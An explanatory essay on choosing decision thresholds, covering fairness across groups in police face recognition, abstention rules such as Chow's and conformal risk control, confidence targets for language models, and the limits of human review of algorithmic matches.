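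Base rates are another, more troubling reason for separate thresholds. If a larger share of one group is in the gallery, a search for someone from that group is more likely to be mated, and the cost rule gives a lower threshold for them. Suppose the software works equally well for two groups, with the bell curves for mated and non-mated scores 2 standard deviations apart in each, but 50% of searches are mated in one group and 20% in the other. With equal costs, the best thresholds are 1.0 and 1.7, which wrongly flag 16% of non-mated searches in the first group and 4.5% in the second. People in the first group would face more false matches because police had arrested a larger share of their group. A police force could reasonably adjust thresholds for differences in what a score means but refuse to adjust them for base rates.

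Separate thresholds also require a person or software to assign a race and sex to every probe, and any mistake would apply the wrong threshold. People of mixed heritage might not fit any of the groups. The laboratory recruited 24 volunteers of mixed or other ethnicity but did not report separate error rates for them.

In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 also makes a single threshold easier to defend than separate thresholds for each group, even when the single threshold has less equal effects. The Act prohibits direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably because of a characteristic such as race or sex. With few exceptions, an organization cannot defend this by showing that it had a good reason. A white woman whom police stopped because her group had a lower threshold might bring such a claim. A single threshold risks indirect discrimination instead, where a rule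 that is the same for everyone puts one group at a particular disadvantage. An organization can defend such a rule by showing that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

Public bodies must also consider how their policies affect equality. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty because it had not done enough to check whether its face recognition software was biased. The ruling requires a force to investigate error rates by group but does not specify which threshold to use. In the US, by contrast, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 explicitly forbids different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests.

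### Fairness criteria that conflict

Choosing thresholds to make groups equal also requires deciding what should be equal. It could be the share of innocent people wrongly flagged, the share of real cases missed, or the share of alerts that are correct, but a system usually cannot equalize all three across groups.

The best-known dispute over different error rates between groups concerned COMPAS, a program US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica published results from Broward County, Florida.

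| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Miss rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of positive predictions that were correct | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica called the program biased because of its unequal error rates. Its developer replied that a positive prediction was about equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that these facts are connected. Rearranging the formula for the positive predictive value (PPV) gives

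$$\text{FPR} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\times\text{TPR}$$

If two groups have the same PPV and true positive rate but different base rates π, their false positive rates must differ. For instance, if in each group 60% of positive predictions were correct and the program caught 60% of reoffenders, base rates of 51% and 39% would give false positive rates of 42% and 26%.

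Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result that applies before anyone sets a threshold. They asked for calibrated probabilities in each group, the same average probability for real cases in both groups, and the same average for non-cases. Call these two averages *x* and *y*. Calibration makes the average over a whole group equal its base rate, so π*x* + (1 − π)*y* = π, which rearranges to

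$$\frac{y}{1-x} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The left side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, and the left side is undefined.

Better software could still reduce the differences between Black and white women in the laboratory's test without violating either theorem. Those differences come from the scores themselves, since the FPIR does not depend on how many searches are mated. But if the share of mated searches differs between groups, a police force that achieves equal error rates will still find that matches are more reliable for one group than for another. It then has to choose between protecting people equally from false matches and making every match equally reliable. When a false match can lead to an arrest, equal protection from false matches seems more important, and officers can allow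 for the difference in reliability.

### A better algorithm

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) describes a test of the software that the Home Office chose for a new national matching service. The test used the same volunteers and photographs as the test of the older software. In non-mated searches, the top score never exceeded 3,051, and in mated searches the right person never scored below 3,981. Any threshold between these scores therefore gave a TPIR of 100% and an FPIR of zero for every group. The software thus achieved the perfect prediction that Kleinberg and colleagues' exception requires, at least for these photographs. The laboratory left out comparisons between a pair of identical twins, who scored as high against each other as true matches do.

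Group differences reappear outside that range. At a threshold of 2,010, the false positive identification rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, though the variation by sex and ethnicity was not statistically significant. At a threshold where the older software wrongly flagged 3.2% of white women, it wrongly flagged 38.5% of Black women. An unnecessarily strict threshold of 8,640 would lead to missed matches in 18% of searches for Black women who are in the database and 3% of searches for Asian men who are in it.

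Of these remedies, only a better algorithm can reduce both false positives and misses in every group. It takes money and time, and its advantage may be smaller in practice than in this test, because poor photographs or a much larger gallery could close the gap between the two ranges of scores. Group differences would then matter again at any threshold. The Home Office promises in its *Summary* (2025) to monitor the service's fairness in use, which will require error rates for each group on the photographs police actually submit.

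## Letting the system decline to answer

A single threshold forces a system to decide every case, even when the score is weak evidence either way. The system can instead decline doubtful cases and leave them to a person or a further test. Someone has to choose how doubtful a case must be before the system declines it, and the best choice depends on the downsides of declining.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out the best policy in papers of 1957 and 1970 on automatic recognition. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and declining costs *d*. If the system's most likely answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it costs 1 − *p* on average. Answering is at least as good as declining when 1 − *p* is no more than *d*, so the system should answer only when

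$$p \ge 1-d$$

If a misread postcode costs a postal service ten times as much as having a clerk read the envelope, *d* is 0.1, and the machine should sort only the letters for which its reading has at least a 90% chance of being correct. When there are only two possible answers, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 50%, so declining is never the better choice if *d* is above 0.5.

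The rule doesn't need accurate probabilities everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with *d* at 0.2, the system only has to determine whether the probability is above 80%. An estimate of 88% leads to the same decision as an estimate of 96%.

Declining more cases prevents more errors, but each additional one tends to prevent fewer, because the system declines the most doubtful cases first. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates Chow's result that the slope of this trade-off equals the penalty for declining a case, *d*. At the best setting for *d* = 0.1, declining another 100 cases would prevent about ten errors, which equals the penalty for declining them.

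### Two thresholds for unequal errors

When a miss and a false positive have different costs, the system needs two cut-offs. Say a false positive costs 10, a miss costs 50 and referring a case to an expert costs 1. For now, assume that the expert is always right. Clearing a case that has probability *p* of being real costs 50*p* on average, and acting on it costs 10(1 − *p*). Clearing is cheaper than referring when *p* is below 1/50, or 2%. Acting is cheaper than referring when 1 − *p* is below 1/10, so *p* must be above 90%. The system should refer everything in between. In general, if a referral costs *r*, the system should

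$$\text{clear if } p<\frac{r}{C_{FN}},\qquad \text{act if } p>1-\frac{r}{C_{FP}}$$

As referrals become more expensive, the two cut-offs move towards each other.

| Cost of a referral | Clear below | Act above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 95% |
| 1 | 2% | 90% |
| 4 | 8% | 60% |
| 8 | 16% | 20% |
| 8.33 | 16.7% | 16.7% |

The two thresholds meet when *r* equals C(FP)·C(FN)/(C(FP) + C(FN)), which here is 500/60, or 8.33. Above that cost, the middle band disappears, and the system should use the ordinary single threshold of 10/(10 + 50), or 16.7%.

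The band can greatly reduce the total cost. In the earlier example of two bell curves 2 standard deviations apart, with 10,000 cases of which 100 are real, the best single threshold misses 69 real cases and wrongly flags 63 others, for a total cost of about 4,070. If each referral costs 1, the system refers 947 cases and misses 26 real ones, and the total falls to about 2,240. It flags only about one case without referring it. When real cases are rare, even a high score seldom means a 90% probability that the case is real, so nearly every case the system does not clear goes to a person.

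The cases nearest 50% are the right ones to decline only if the two errors are equally bad. With the errors weighted as above, the riskiest case for the system to decide alone has a probability of 16.7%, and a case at 10% is as risky as one at 50%. Bench (2026), in *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences*, compared discarding the predictions nearest 50% with discarding those with the highest expected loss, using software that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from wearable sensors. The second method generally led to lower losses when one error was much worse than the other and the software kept most of its predictions.

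If a system does not output probabilities, its user can find both cut-offs on the ROC curve by minimizing total cost over pairs of points. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) reports that this method is equivalent to Chow's rule in theory but has done better on real data, where probabilities are inexact. For users who don't know the costs, it proposes setting two limits on how often the system may decline.

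### Coverage and selective risk

*Coverage* is the share of cases a system answers, and *selective risk* is its error rate on those it answers. Suppose a system answers ten questions with confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.40, and its answers at 0.85, 0.60 and 0.40 are wrong. The table shows what happens if it withholds answers below a minimum confidence. In the last two columns, each wrong answer counts as 1 and each withheld answer as *d*.

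| Minimum confidence | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk | Cost, *d* = 0.1 | Cost, *d* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 40% | 0 | 0% | **0.6** | 2.4 |
| 0.85 | 50% | 1 | 20% | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.70 | 70% | 1 | 14% | 1.3 | **2.2** |
| 0.55 | 90% | 2 | 22% | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 0.40 | 100% | 3 | 30% | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Someone who can't quantify how bad it is to decline can still choose a row. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to do so: setting a maximum selective risk and answering as many cases as possible within it, or setting a minimum coverage and making as few errors as possible. Each choice implies a value of *d*, just as a limit on false positives implies a cost ratio.

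*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) measured the trade-off for ResNet-50, an image classifier with 1,000 categories.

| Target error rate | Images answered | Errors among answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 26% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 49% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 65% | 9.9% |
| 20% | 87% | 19.6% |
| 25% | 96% | 24.5% |

Today's classifiers make fewer errors but face the same kind of trade-off. Here, cutting the error rate from 10% to 2% meant giving up more than half of the answers.

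### Guaranteeing an error rate

A threshold that gives 2% errors on a test sample may do worse on new cases, partly because the user picked it for doing well on that sample. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method allows for this. The user chooses a target error rate and a small acceptable chance of exceeding it, such as 0.1%, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Collect labelled cases that the developer did not use for training, and sort them by the system's confidence.
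2. Try a threshold, and count the cases the system would answer and its errors on them.
3. Calculate the highest true error rate that could plausibly have produced so few errors.
4. If that rate is below the target, lower the threshold so that the system answers more cases. If not, raise it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, halving the range of possible thresholds each time.

Each round is another chance for a lucky sample to mislead the user, so the method divides the 0.1% among the rounds. With 5,000 cases there are 13 rounds, so "plausibly" in step 3 means with a probability of at least 1 in 13,000. Strict targets therefore require many answered cases. Even a system that made no errors would have to answer about 940 of the sample cases before the user could certify an error rate of 1%.

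Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 images from a collection of small photographs in ten classes to set the threshold for a target error rate of 1%. The classifier then answered for 79% of another 5,000 images from the collection and got 0.92% of those answers wrong.

*Conformal risk control*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced, uses a simpler calculation and makes a different promise. It controls the average of any bounded loss that never increases as the system becomes more cautious. For a system that can decline, the loss could be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer or none. The steps are:

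1. Choose a limit α on the average loss, and collect *n* labelled cases.
2. For each threshold, count the wrong answers the system would give.
3. Add one, as if the next case were certain to go wrong, and divide by *n* + 1.
4. Use the lowest threshold at which the result is no more than α.

With 999 labelled cases and a limit of 2%, the user picks the lowest threshold that gives at most 19 wrong answers, because (19 + 1)/1,000 is 2%. The added 1 counts the next case, whose outcome is unknown, as a wrong answer. If that case comes from the same population as the labelled ones, it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so its expected loss is the average over all of them, which is at most 2%.

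*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, explains that the promise holds on average over possible calibration samples as well as new cases. An unlucky sample can therefore give a threshold that breaks the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the method to software that outlines growths in images of the gut, with a limit of 10% on the share of each growth missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, about 45% of the splits exceeded 10%, though some of that variation came from the choice of test images. A hospital that calibrates its system only once may prefer Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee, which fails for at most one sample in a thousand.

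Conformal risk control also can't limit selective risk directly, because raising the minimum confidence can increase selective risk. In the table of ten answers, raising it from 0.70 to 0.85 withholds two right answers and increases the selective risk from 14% to 20%. With the loss used above, the method limits wrong answers as a share of all cases received. If that share is 2% and the system answers half the cases, 4% of its answers are wrong.

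Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the basic method can fail by almost any amount when the loss sometimes rises as the threshold gets stricter. They fix this by replacing the loss at each threshold with the worst loss at that threshold or any stricter one, which is safe but can make the system decline far more often than necessary. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that a guarantee is still possible if adding or removing one calibration case hardly changes the chosen threshold.

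### Why a new base rate voids the guarantee

Both guarantees assume that new cases come from the same population as the labelled ones. A change in the base rate breaks this assumption even if real cases and non-cases each look the same as before.

In the bell-curve example with referrals, the system clears about 9,050 of 10,000 people, and 26 of those (0.3%) have the disease. If the base rate rises from 1% to 10% and the score thresholds stay the same, the system clears about 8,460 people, of whom 258 (3%) have the disease. A guarantee that the error rate among cleared people is at most 0.5% would therefore be true for the original population but false for the new one. Nothing in the guarantee would reveal this, though the user might notice that the share of people the system doesn't clear has risen from 9.5% to 15%, which can be measured without labels.

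If only the base rate has changed, a user who knows both the old and new rates can correct the calculation by reweighting the labelled cases. In this example, each real case would count ten times as much and each non-case about 0.9 times as much. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends conformal guarantees to other kinds of change. Without reliable information about the change, a fresh labelled sample is safer.

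If the data get worse, confidence may stop separating right answers from wrong ones. Bench added random noise to the heart-rhythm recordings. The published counts imply that, on the original recordings, declining the half of predictions with confidence nearest 50% cut the error rate from 25% to 9%. On the noisy recordings, declining half the predictions left the error rate at 43%.

### Learning to defer

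Chow's rule assigns every referral the same penalty, but experts also make mistakes, and more on some cases than on others. A system should refer a case when the expert is likely to improve on its answer by enough to justify the expert's time. This approach is called *learning to defer*.

A system reads 100 blurred scans and 100 scans of a rare disease, and can refer either type to a radiologist. On the blurred scans, the system is right 80% of the time and the radiologist 75%. On the rare-disease scans, the system is right 90% of the time and the radiologist 99%. If declining counts as 0.15 of an error, a system following Chow's rule refers the blurred scans, where its chance of being wrong is 20%, and keeps the rare-disease scans, where it is 10%. This leads to 25 errors on the blurred scans and 10 on the others, for a total of 35. Referring only the rare-disease scans would take the same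 amount of the radiologist's time and lead to 21 errors, 20 on the blurred scans and 1 on the others.

The same correction applies to the two-threshold rule. If the expert in the earlier example misses 10% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of non-cases, the expected loss from a referral is 1 for the expert's time, plus 5*p* for misses and 0.5(1 − *p*) for false positives. The system should then clear cases below 3.3% and act on those above 59%, instead of 2% and 90%.

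To learn where the expert does better, the system needs training cases that include both the true outcome and the expert's judgement. One method adds "defer" to the list of possible answers and counts it as correct whenever the expert was right. The system can then learn to concentrate on the cases that experts find hard. But it learns from particular experts working under particular conditions, and their error rates may change once they see only the cases the system declines.

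### Confidence targets for language models

A language model can also decline to answer by replying "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models guess too often because most tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for "I don't know". A guess might be right, so it always has a higher expected score on those tests.

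Their proposal is to state a confidence target *t* with each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when *p* is above *t*. This is Chow's rule with *d* = 1 − *t*. A wrong answer costs 1 point at a target of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which would make answering worthwhile above 67%.)

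The scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA test without stating any penalty for wrong answers. Per 100 questions, o4-mini gave 20.6 right answers and 76.8 wrong ones, while GPT-5-mini gave 16.0 right and 20.8 wrong and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly. If each right answer earns 1 point and each wrong answer loses 1, o4-mini scores −56 and GPT-5-mini scores −5, though a model that declined every question would beat both with a score of 0.

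Kalai and colleagues want the target in the prompt because a wrong answer harms some users more than others. This could let users control the operating point without access to the model's internal scores, but only if models act on the target.

### Whether models respond to stated stakes

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) told 11 frontier models the penalty for a wrong answer and asked them to maximize their expected score on questions in mathematics, medicine and science. The models almost never declined, even when the penalty rose from 1 to 100. At a penalty of 100, where a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure, the models scored lower than they would have by declining every question.

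Kalai and colleagues' 2026 study tested four newer models on harder questions about obscure facts and had better results. The prompt stated the confidence cut-off, so the models didn't have to work it out from a penalty. The models generally declined more as the cut-off rose. The table gives average scores per question when a wrong answer loses 1 point. In the last column, the model answered twice and declined if it judged the two answers inconsistent.

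| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule helped all four models, but without the consistency check they all still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they were still answering many questions they should have declined. Newer, stronger models may do better.

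A model also has its own threshold when the instructions don't give one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, tended to answer unless its confidence fell below about 39%. That threshold is right if a wrong answer loses about 0.6 points for every point a right answer gains, but it is far too low for medical or legal questions. Gemma declined more often when the instructions gave a higher threshold.

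Declining more often does not show that a model is following the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) measured the effect of the threshold's value separately from the effect of the prompt's wording, using 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated threshold of 0.75, the models declined 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share declined by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models declined slightly less often at the higher threshold.

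Some of these models may have estimated their own accuracy poorly, so Moon also gave them the probability that their answer was right. They still hardly responded to the threshold, averaging 0.04 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 on this test, yet their decisions about their own answers barely changed with the threshold.

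The alternative is to apply the threshold outside the model. Moon had each model answer every question, then asked it separately whether the answer was correct. Moon converted the model's internal probability of "true" into a calibrated probability and kept only the answers for which this was above the threshold.

| Threshold | Answered, "I abstain" line | Of those, right | Answered, external threshold | Of those, right |
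|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

The external threshold controls coverage as intended. It scored clearly better at 0.5, but at 0.75 the difference in score was too small to be sure of. By Moon's account, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) likewise found that models hardly changed how often they declined as the penalty changed, and that applying a threshold to their stated confidence afterwards improved the results.

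The table makes the external threshold look better than it is, because Moon calibrated it on the same set of questions. When Moon calibrated it on trivia questions and used it on PopQA, a set that includes many obscure subjects, the models answered 29% of questions at a threshold of 0.75 and scored worse than if they had declined every question.

Developers can also train models to decline. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), training with one fixed penalty gives a model only one operating point. The paper instead describes training models to follow whatever confidence target the prompt states, and reports fine control over the target with no external threshold. Such training can be fragile, as Moon found with a 7-billion-parameter model. After training on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, the model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17%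 at 0.3, where it should have answered more. Training on four thresholds corrected the order, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share of questions it answered at 0.75 from 5% to 93%.

For now, a user who needs a particular error rate should not rely on a number in the prompt. An external threshold is more predictable, as long as the user can get a score for each answer and checks it regularly.

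### When declining widens gaps between groups

Declining doubtful cases usually lowers the average error rate, but it can raise the rate for one group. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) calls this an "insidious failure mode", because the system appears to work well to anyone who looks only at the average.

It happens when a system is confidently wrong about one group. A model might learn to recognize a lung condition partly from the tube doctors insert to treat it, and then confidently clear patients who have the condition but haven't been treated. The numbers below are invented to show the effect, with 1,000 cases in each group.

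| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, answering everything | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Cases answered after declining | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Errors among those | 16 | 140 | 156 |
| Selective risk | 2% | 35% | 13% |

The average error rate falls from 20% to 13%, but in group B it rises from 30% to 35%, because most of the answers the system withholds there are correct. A stricter threshold might make this worse.

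The 2020 paper also found that declining can work well if the model is equally accurate for every group before it declines anything. The survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) describes the suggested remedy, a training method that concentrates on the group with the highest error rate. The method usually requires knowing which group each training case belongs to. A developer who doesn't have group labels for the whole training set can still label a test sample by group and draw a risk-coverage curve for each group.

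Selective risk also does not measure what happens to declined cases, and *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* acknowledges that it did not consider the downsides of declining or whether different coverage is fair. In the invented example, suppose experts take over the declined cases and get 5% of them wrong. Group A then has 26 errors, or 2.6%, and group B has 170, or 17%. Both error rates are lower than when the system answered everything, and the gap between them shrinks from 20 percentage points to 14. If declining instead means a long delay or no service, group B bears most of the burden, because the system declines 60% of its cases and 20% of group A's. An organization should therefore compare groups on final outcomes for all cases, including declined ones, as well as on the system's answers.

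## What human review adds to the threshold

When a system declines a case or returns a list of candidates, a person usually makes the next decision. That reviewer is in effect a second test, with their own true positive and false positive rates.

### Two tests in series

In the National Physical Laboratory's test of the older police database software, a threshold of 0.80 returned the right person in 99.0% of mated searches and a stranger in 2.7% of non-mated ones. Suppose a reviewer then confirms 90% of the right candidates and wrongly confirms one wrong candidate in five. If the reviewer's errors are independent of the software's, the rates multiply:

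$$\text{TPIR} = 0.990\times 0.90 = 89.1\%, \qquad \text{FPIR} = 0.027\times 0.20 = 0.54\%$$

The reviewer removes four-fifths of the false positives but raises the miss rate from 1% to about 11%. Whether this reduces total harm depends on the base rate and on how bad a false positive is compared with a miss. In 2,000 searches, half of them mated, the reviewer prevents about 22 false positives and rejects the right person 99 times. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, the check then reduces total harm only if a false positive is more than 4.6 times as bad as a miss. If one search in ten is mated, the check reduces total harm if a false positive is more than about half as bad as a miss.

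A stricter threshold might help more than adding a reviewer. At 0.85, the software alone had fewer misses and fewer false positives than the software and this imaginary reviewer together at 0.80. But the test used clear photographs. With poor ones, a reviewer can notice things the score leaves out, such as a tattoo, or see that the image is too blurred to compare.

### Why the errors are not independent

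The 0.54% figure assumes that the reviewer can reject the software's wrong candidates as easily as other strangers. But a search of 180,000 photographs picks out the strangers who look most like the probe. People and software both match faces by resemblance, so the reviewer is more likely to accept a stranger whom the software has wrongly matched.

Suppose that in 500 of 10,000 non-mated searches, the gallery contains a close lookalike. The software returns the lookalike in 250 of those searches and returns somebody in only 20 of the other 9,500, which gives an FPIR of 2.7%. The reviewer would accept 60% of the lookalikes and about 18% of the other strangers, which still averages one in five over all 10,000 searches. But the reviewer sees mostly lookalikes, and confirms 150 of them and about 4 of the others. The combined FPIR is therefore 1.5%, nearly three times what it would be if the reviewer's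 errors were independent of the software's. If the reviewer ranked faces by resemblance exactly as the software does, the check would remove no false positives.

Multiplying the rates still works if the force measures the reviewer's error rate on wrong candidates that the software has returned. An error rate measured on random pairs of strangers will be too low. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives another reason to doubt that a human check is enough: the software is often more accurate than people, and it makes its mistakes on difficult cases that people may be unable to correct.

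Adding a second reviewer raises the same problem. The Home Office describes a procedure for the Police National Database in which a trained operator compares the images and passes any confirmed match to an investigating officer, who reviews it again. If the operator and the officer each wrongly accepted one stranger in five, and their errors were independent, the FPIR would fall to about 0.1%. But the two reviewers' errors are probably not independent, because the officer looks at the same two photographs and the only strangers the officer sees are those the software and the operator have already wrongly matched.

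### How well people choose from candidate lists

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on candidate lists from a system that screens passport applications for identity fraud. Participants had to decide whether any candidate was the applicant. Students made errors on more than half of the lists for adults and more than 60% of those for children. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners, who had much more training, beat both groups by 20 percentage points but still had a substantial error rate.

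Practice alone seems to do little, perhaps because officers seldom learn which of their decisions were wrong. Because the groups differ, "a trained person checks every match" is also a weak assurance unless a force says what training the person had and how well they score on lists like these.

In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) compared people with software on 20 difficult pairs of photographs. The median area under the ROC curve was 0.93 for forensic facial examiners and 0.68 for students, and the best of four algorithms reached 0.96. The examiners could use their own tools and take months over the task, far longer than an operator has for a routine search. Averaging one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's gave better results than averaging two examiners' ratings. The examiner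 and the algorithm apparently made somewhat different mistakes, and a second test is useful only to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the first.

That study collected the human and computer judgements separately before combining them. A police reviewer usually sees the software's opinion first.

### Ranks, scores and suggestions

The Metropolitan Police gives its reviewers the potential matches in ranked order, with their similarity scores. Both the order and the scores may influence the reviewers' decisions, because people tend to go along with a machine's suggestions (*automation bias*).

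The best evidence about how ranking affects reviewers comes from fingerprint examination. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, added 3,680 computer-generated lists to the normal work of 23 fingerprint examiners and varied where the matching print appeared. False identifications were more likely near the top of the list, even when the correct print was further down. The position of the correct print also affected how often examiners missed it. The examiners were experienced and believed they were doing real casework, so ranking probably affects people comparing faces too.

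Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. Some saw a label giving an earlier decision that the faces belonged to the same person or to different people. The labels shifted the ratings by a full step on the response scale, which replicated earlier findings. The effect was the same whether the volunteers thought a computer or a person had made the earlier decision, so an investigating officer may rely on an operator's confirmation just as an operator relies on the software.

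Volunteers who saw labels could tell matching from non-matching pairs as well as those who didn't. In signal detection terms, *d′* stayed the same and the threshold moved. Seeing a high score therefore makes a reviewer more lenient towards the non-matching candidates that the software scored highest. The score also affects the outcome twice, first by determining whether a candidate reaches the reviewer and then by influencing the reviewer's decision.

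One remedy is to hide the scores and shuffle the candidates until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. But the ranking is useful, because in the laboratory's test the right person, when present, was almost always first. Shuffling a long list would therefore waste time and might lead a tired reviewer to miss the match. With a list of five or six faces, both problems are small, and shuffling seems worthwhile.

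### Lowering the threshold because someone will check

A force that considers a lenient threshold safe because a person will reject the wrong faces is leaving most of the decision to that reviewer. The lenient threshold also changes the mix of cases the reviewer sees. The table applies the laboratory's error rates to 10,000 searches, one in ten of them mated. It assumes the same reviewer as in the first example, who confirms 90% of right candidates and 20% of wrong ones. It leaves out any strangers listed beside the right person.

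| Threshold | Searches to review | Share that include the right person | Rightly confirmed | Wrongly confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 992 | 98% | 877 | 4 |
| 0.80 | 1,233 | 80% | 891 | 49 |
| 0.70 | 3,932 | 25% | 898 | 587 |
| None | 10,000 | 10% | 900 | 1,800 |

Moving from 0.85 to 0.70 finds about 20 more people and wrongly confirms about 580 more. It also quadruples the reviewer's work.

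The table makes the lenient thresholds look better than they are, because it assumes that the reviewer's error rates stay the same as the share of right answers falls from 98% to 10%. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

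This *low-prevalence effect* also appears in professionals at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added mammograms with known results to the ordinary caseload of a breast screening clinic, slowly enough that cancers remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%.

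Suppose the face reviewer similarly becomes stricter at a threshold of 0.70, confirming 75% of the right candidates and 10% of the wrong ones. In the table's 10,000 searches, the force would find about 750 people, fewer than the 877 it finds at 0.85, and would still wrongly confirm about 290. A reviewer who becomes stricter as right answers become rarer is applying the cost rule as if both errors were equally bad, but a force that lowered the threshold to avoid misses wants the reviewer to be more lenient.

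With a very strict threshold, a reviewer nearly always sees the right person and may stop looking for the exception. Papesh and Goldinger (2014), in *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected*, had participants compare photographs taken about a year and a half apart. Participants missed a larger share of the mismatches when only 10% of the pairs showed different people than when 50% did. Letting them correct their answers or take a second look did not remove the effect. Even so, far fewer wrong candidates reach the reviewer at a strict threshold. At 0.85, a reviewer who accepted all of them would make 18 wrong confirmations in 10,000 searches.

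### What inspectors found in the UK

When the laboratory's results showed large differences in false positives between groups, the Home Office pointed to manual safeguards. It said that a trained user and an investigating officer had always had to check potential matches, and that police treat search results as intelligence, not evidence, and must look for corroboration before acting. Police leaders reissued the training and guidance. But the APCC (2025), which represents the elected police and crime commissioners, attributed the lack of known harm more to luck than to design.

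The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to look at how forces use these searches, and the inspectorate reported in November 2026. According to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, police ran 291,341 searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. The inspectors found that officers sometimes placed "excessive reliance on potential matches" without enough checks. Police also did not always record their use of the technology, so someone could become a suspect with no record of why.

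The 74% figure does not measure how often the software was right. If its FPIR in use was 2.7%, as in the laboratory, then about 74% of searches must have been for people in the gallery, and nearly all the lists included the right person. If only 10% of searches were for people in the gallery, the FPIR must have been about 71%, and only 13% of the lists included the right person. The second case is plausible for a gallery of 19 million images, and in that case correct identification would depend mostly on the reviewers.

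The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner reports that about 98% of Police Scotland's searches fail to produce a potential match, and counts 57 matches or leads from 3,813 searches of the Police National Database. These figures seem to reflect what remained after review, while the 74% reflects what the software returned. If the software returned candidates equally often in Scotland, only about one list in 50 produced a match or lead. Reviewers would then face a prevalence at which people in the laboratory studies missed many targets.

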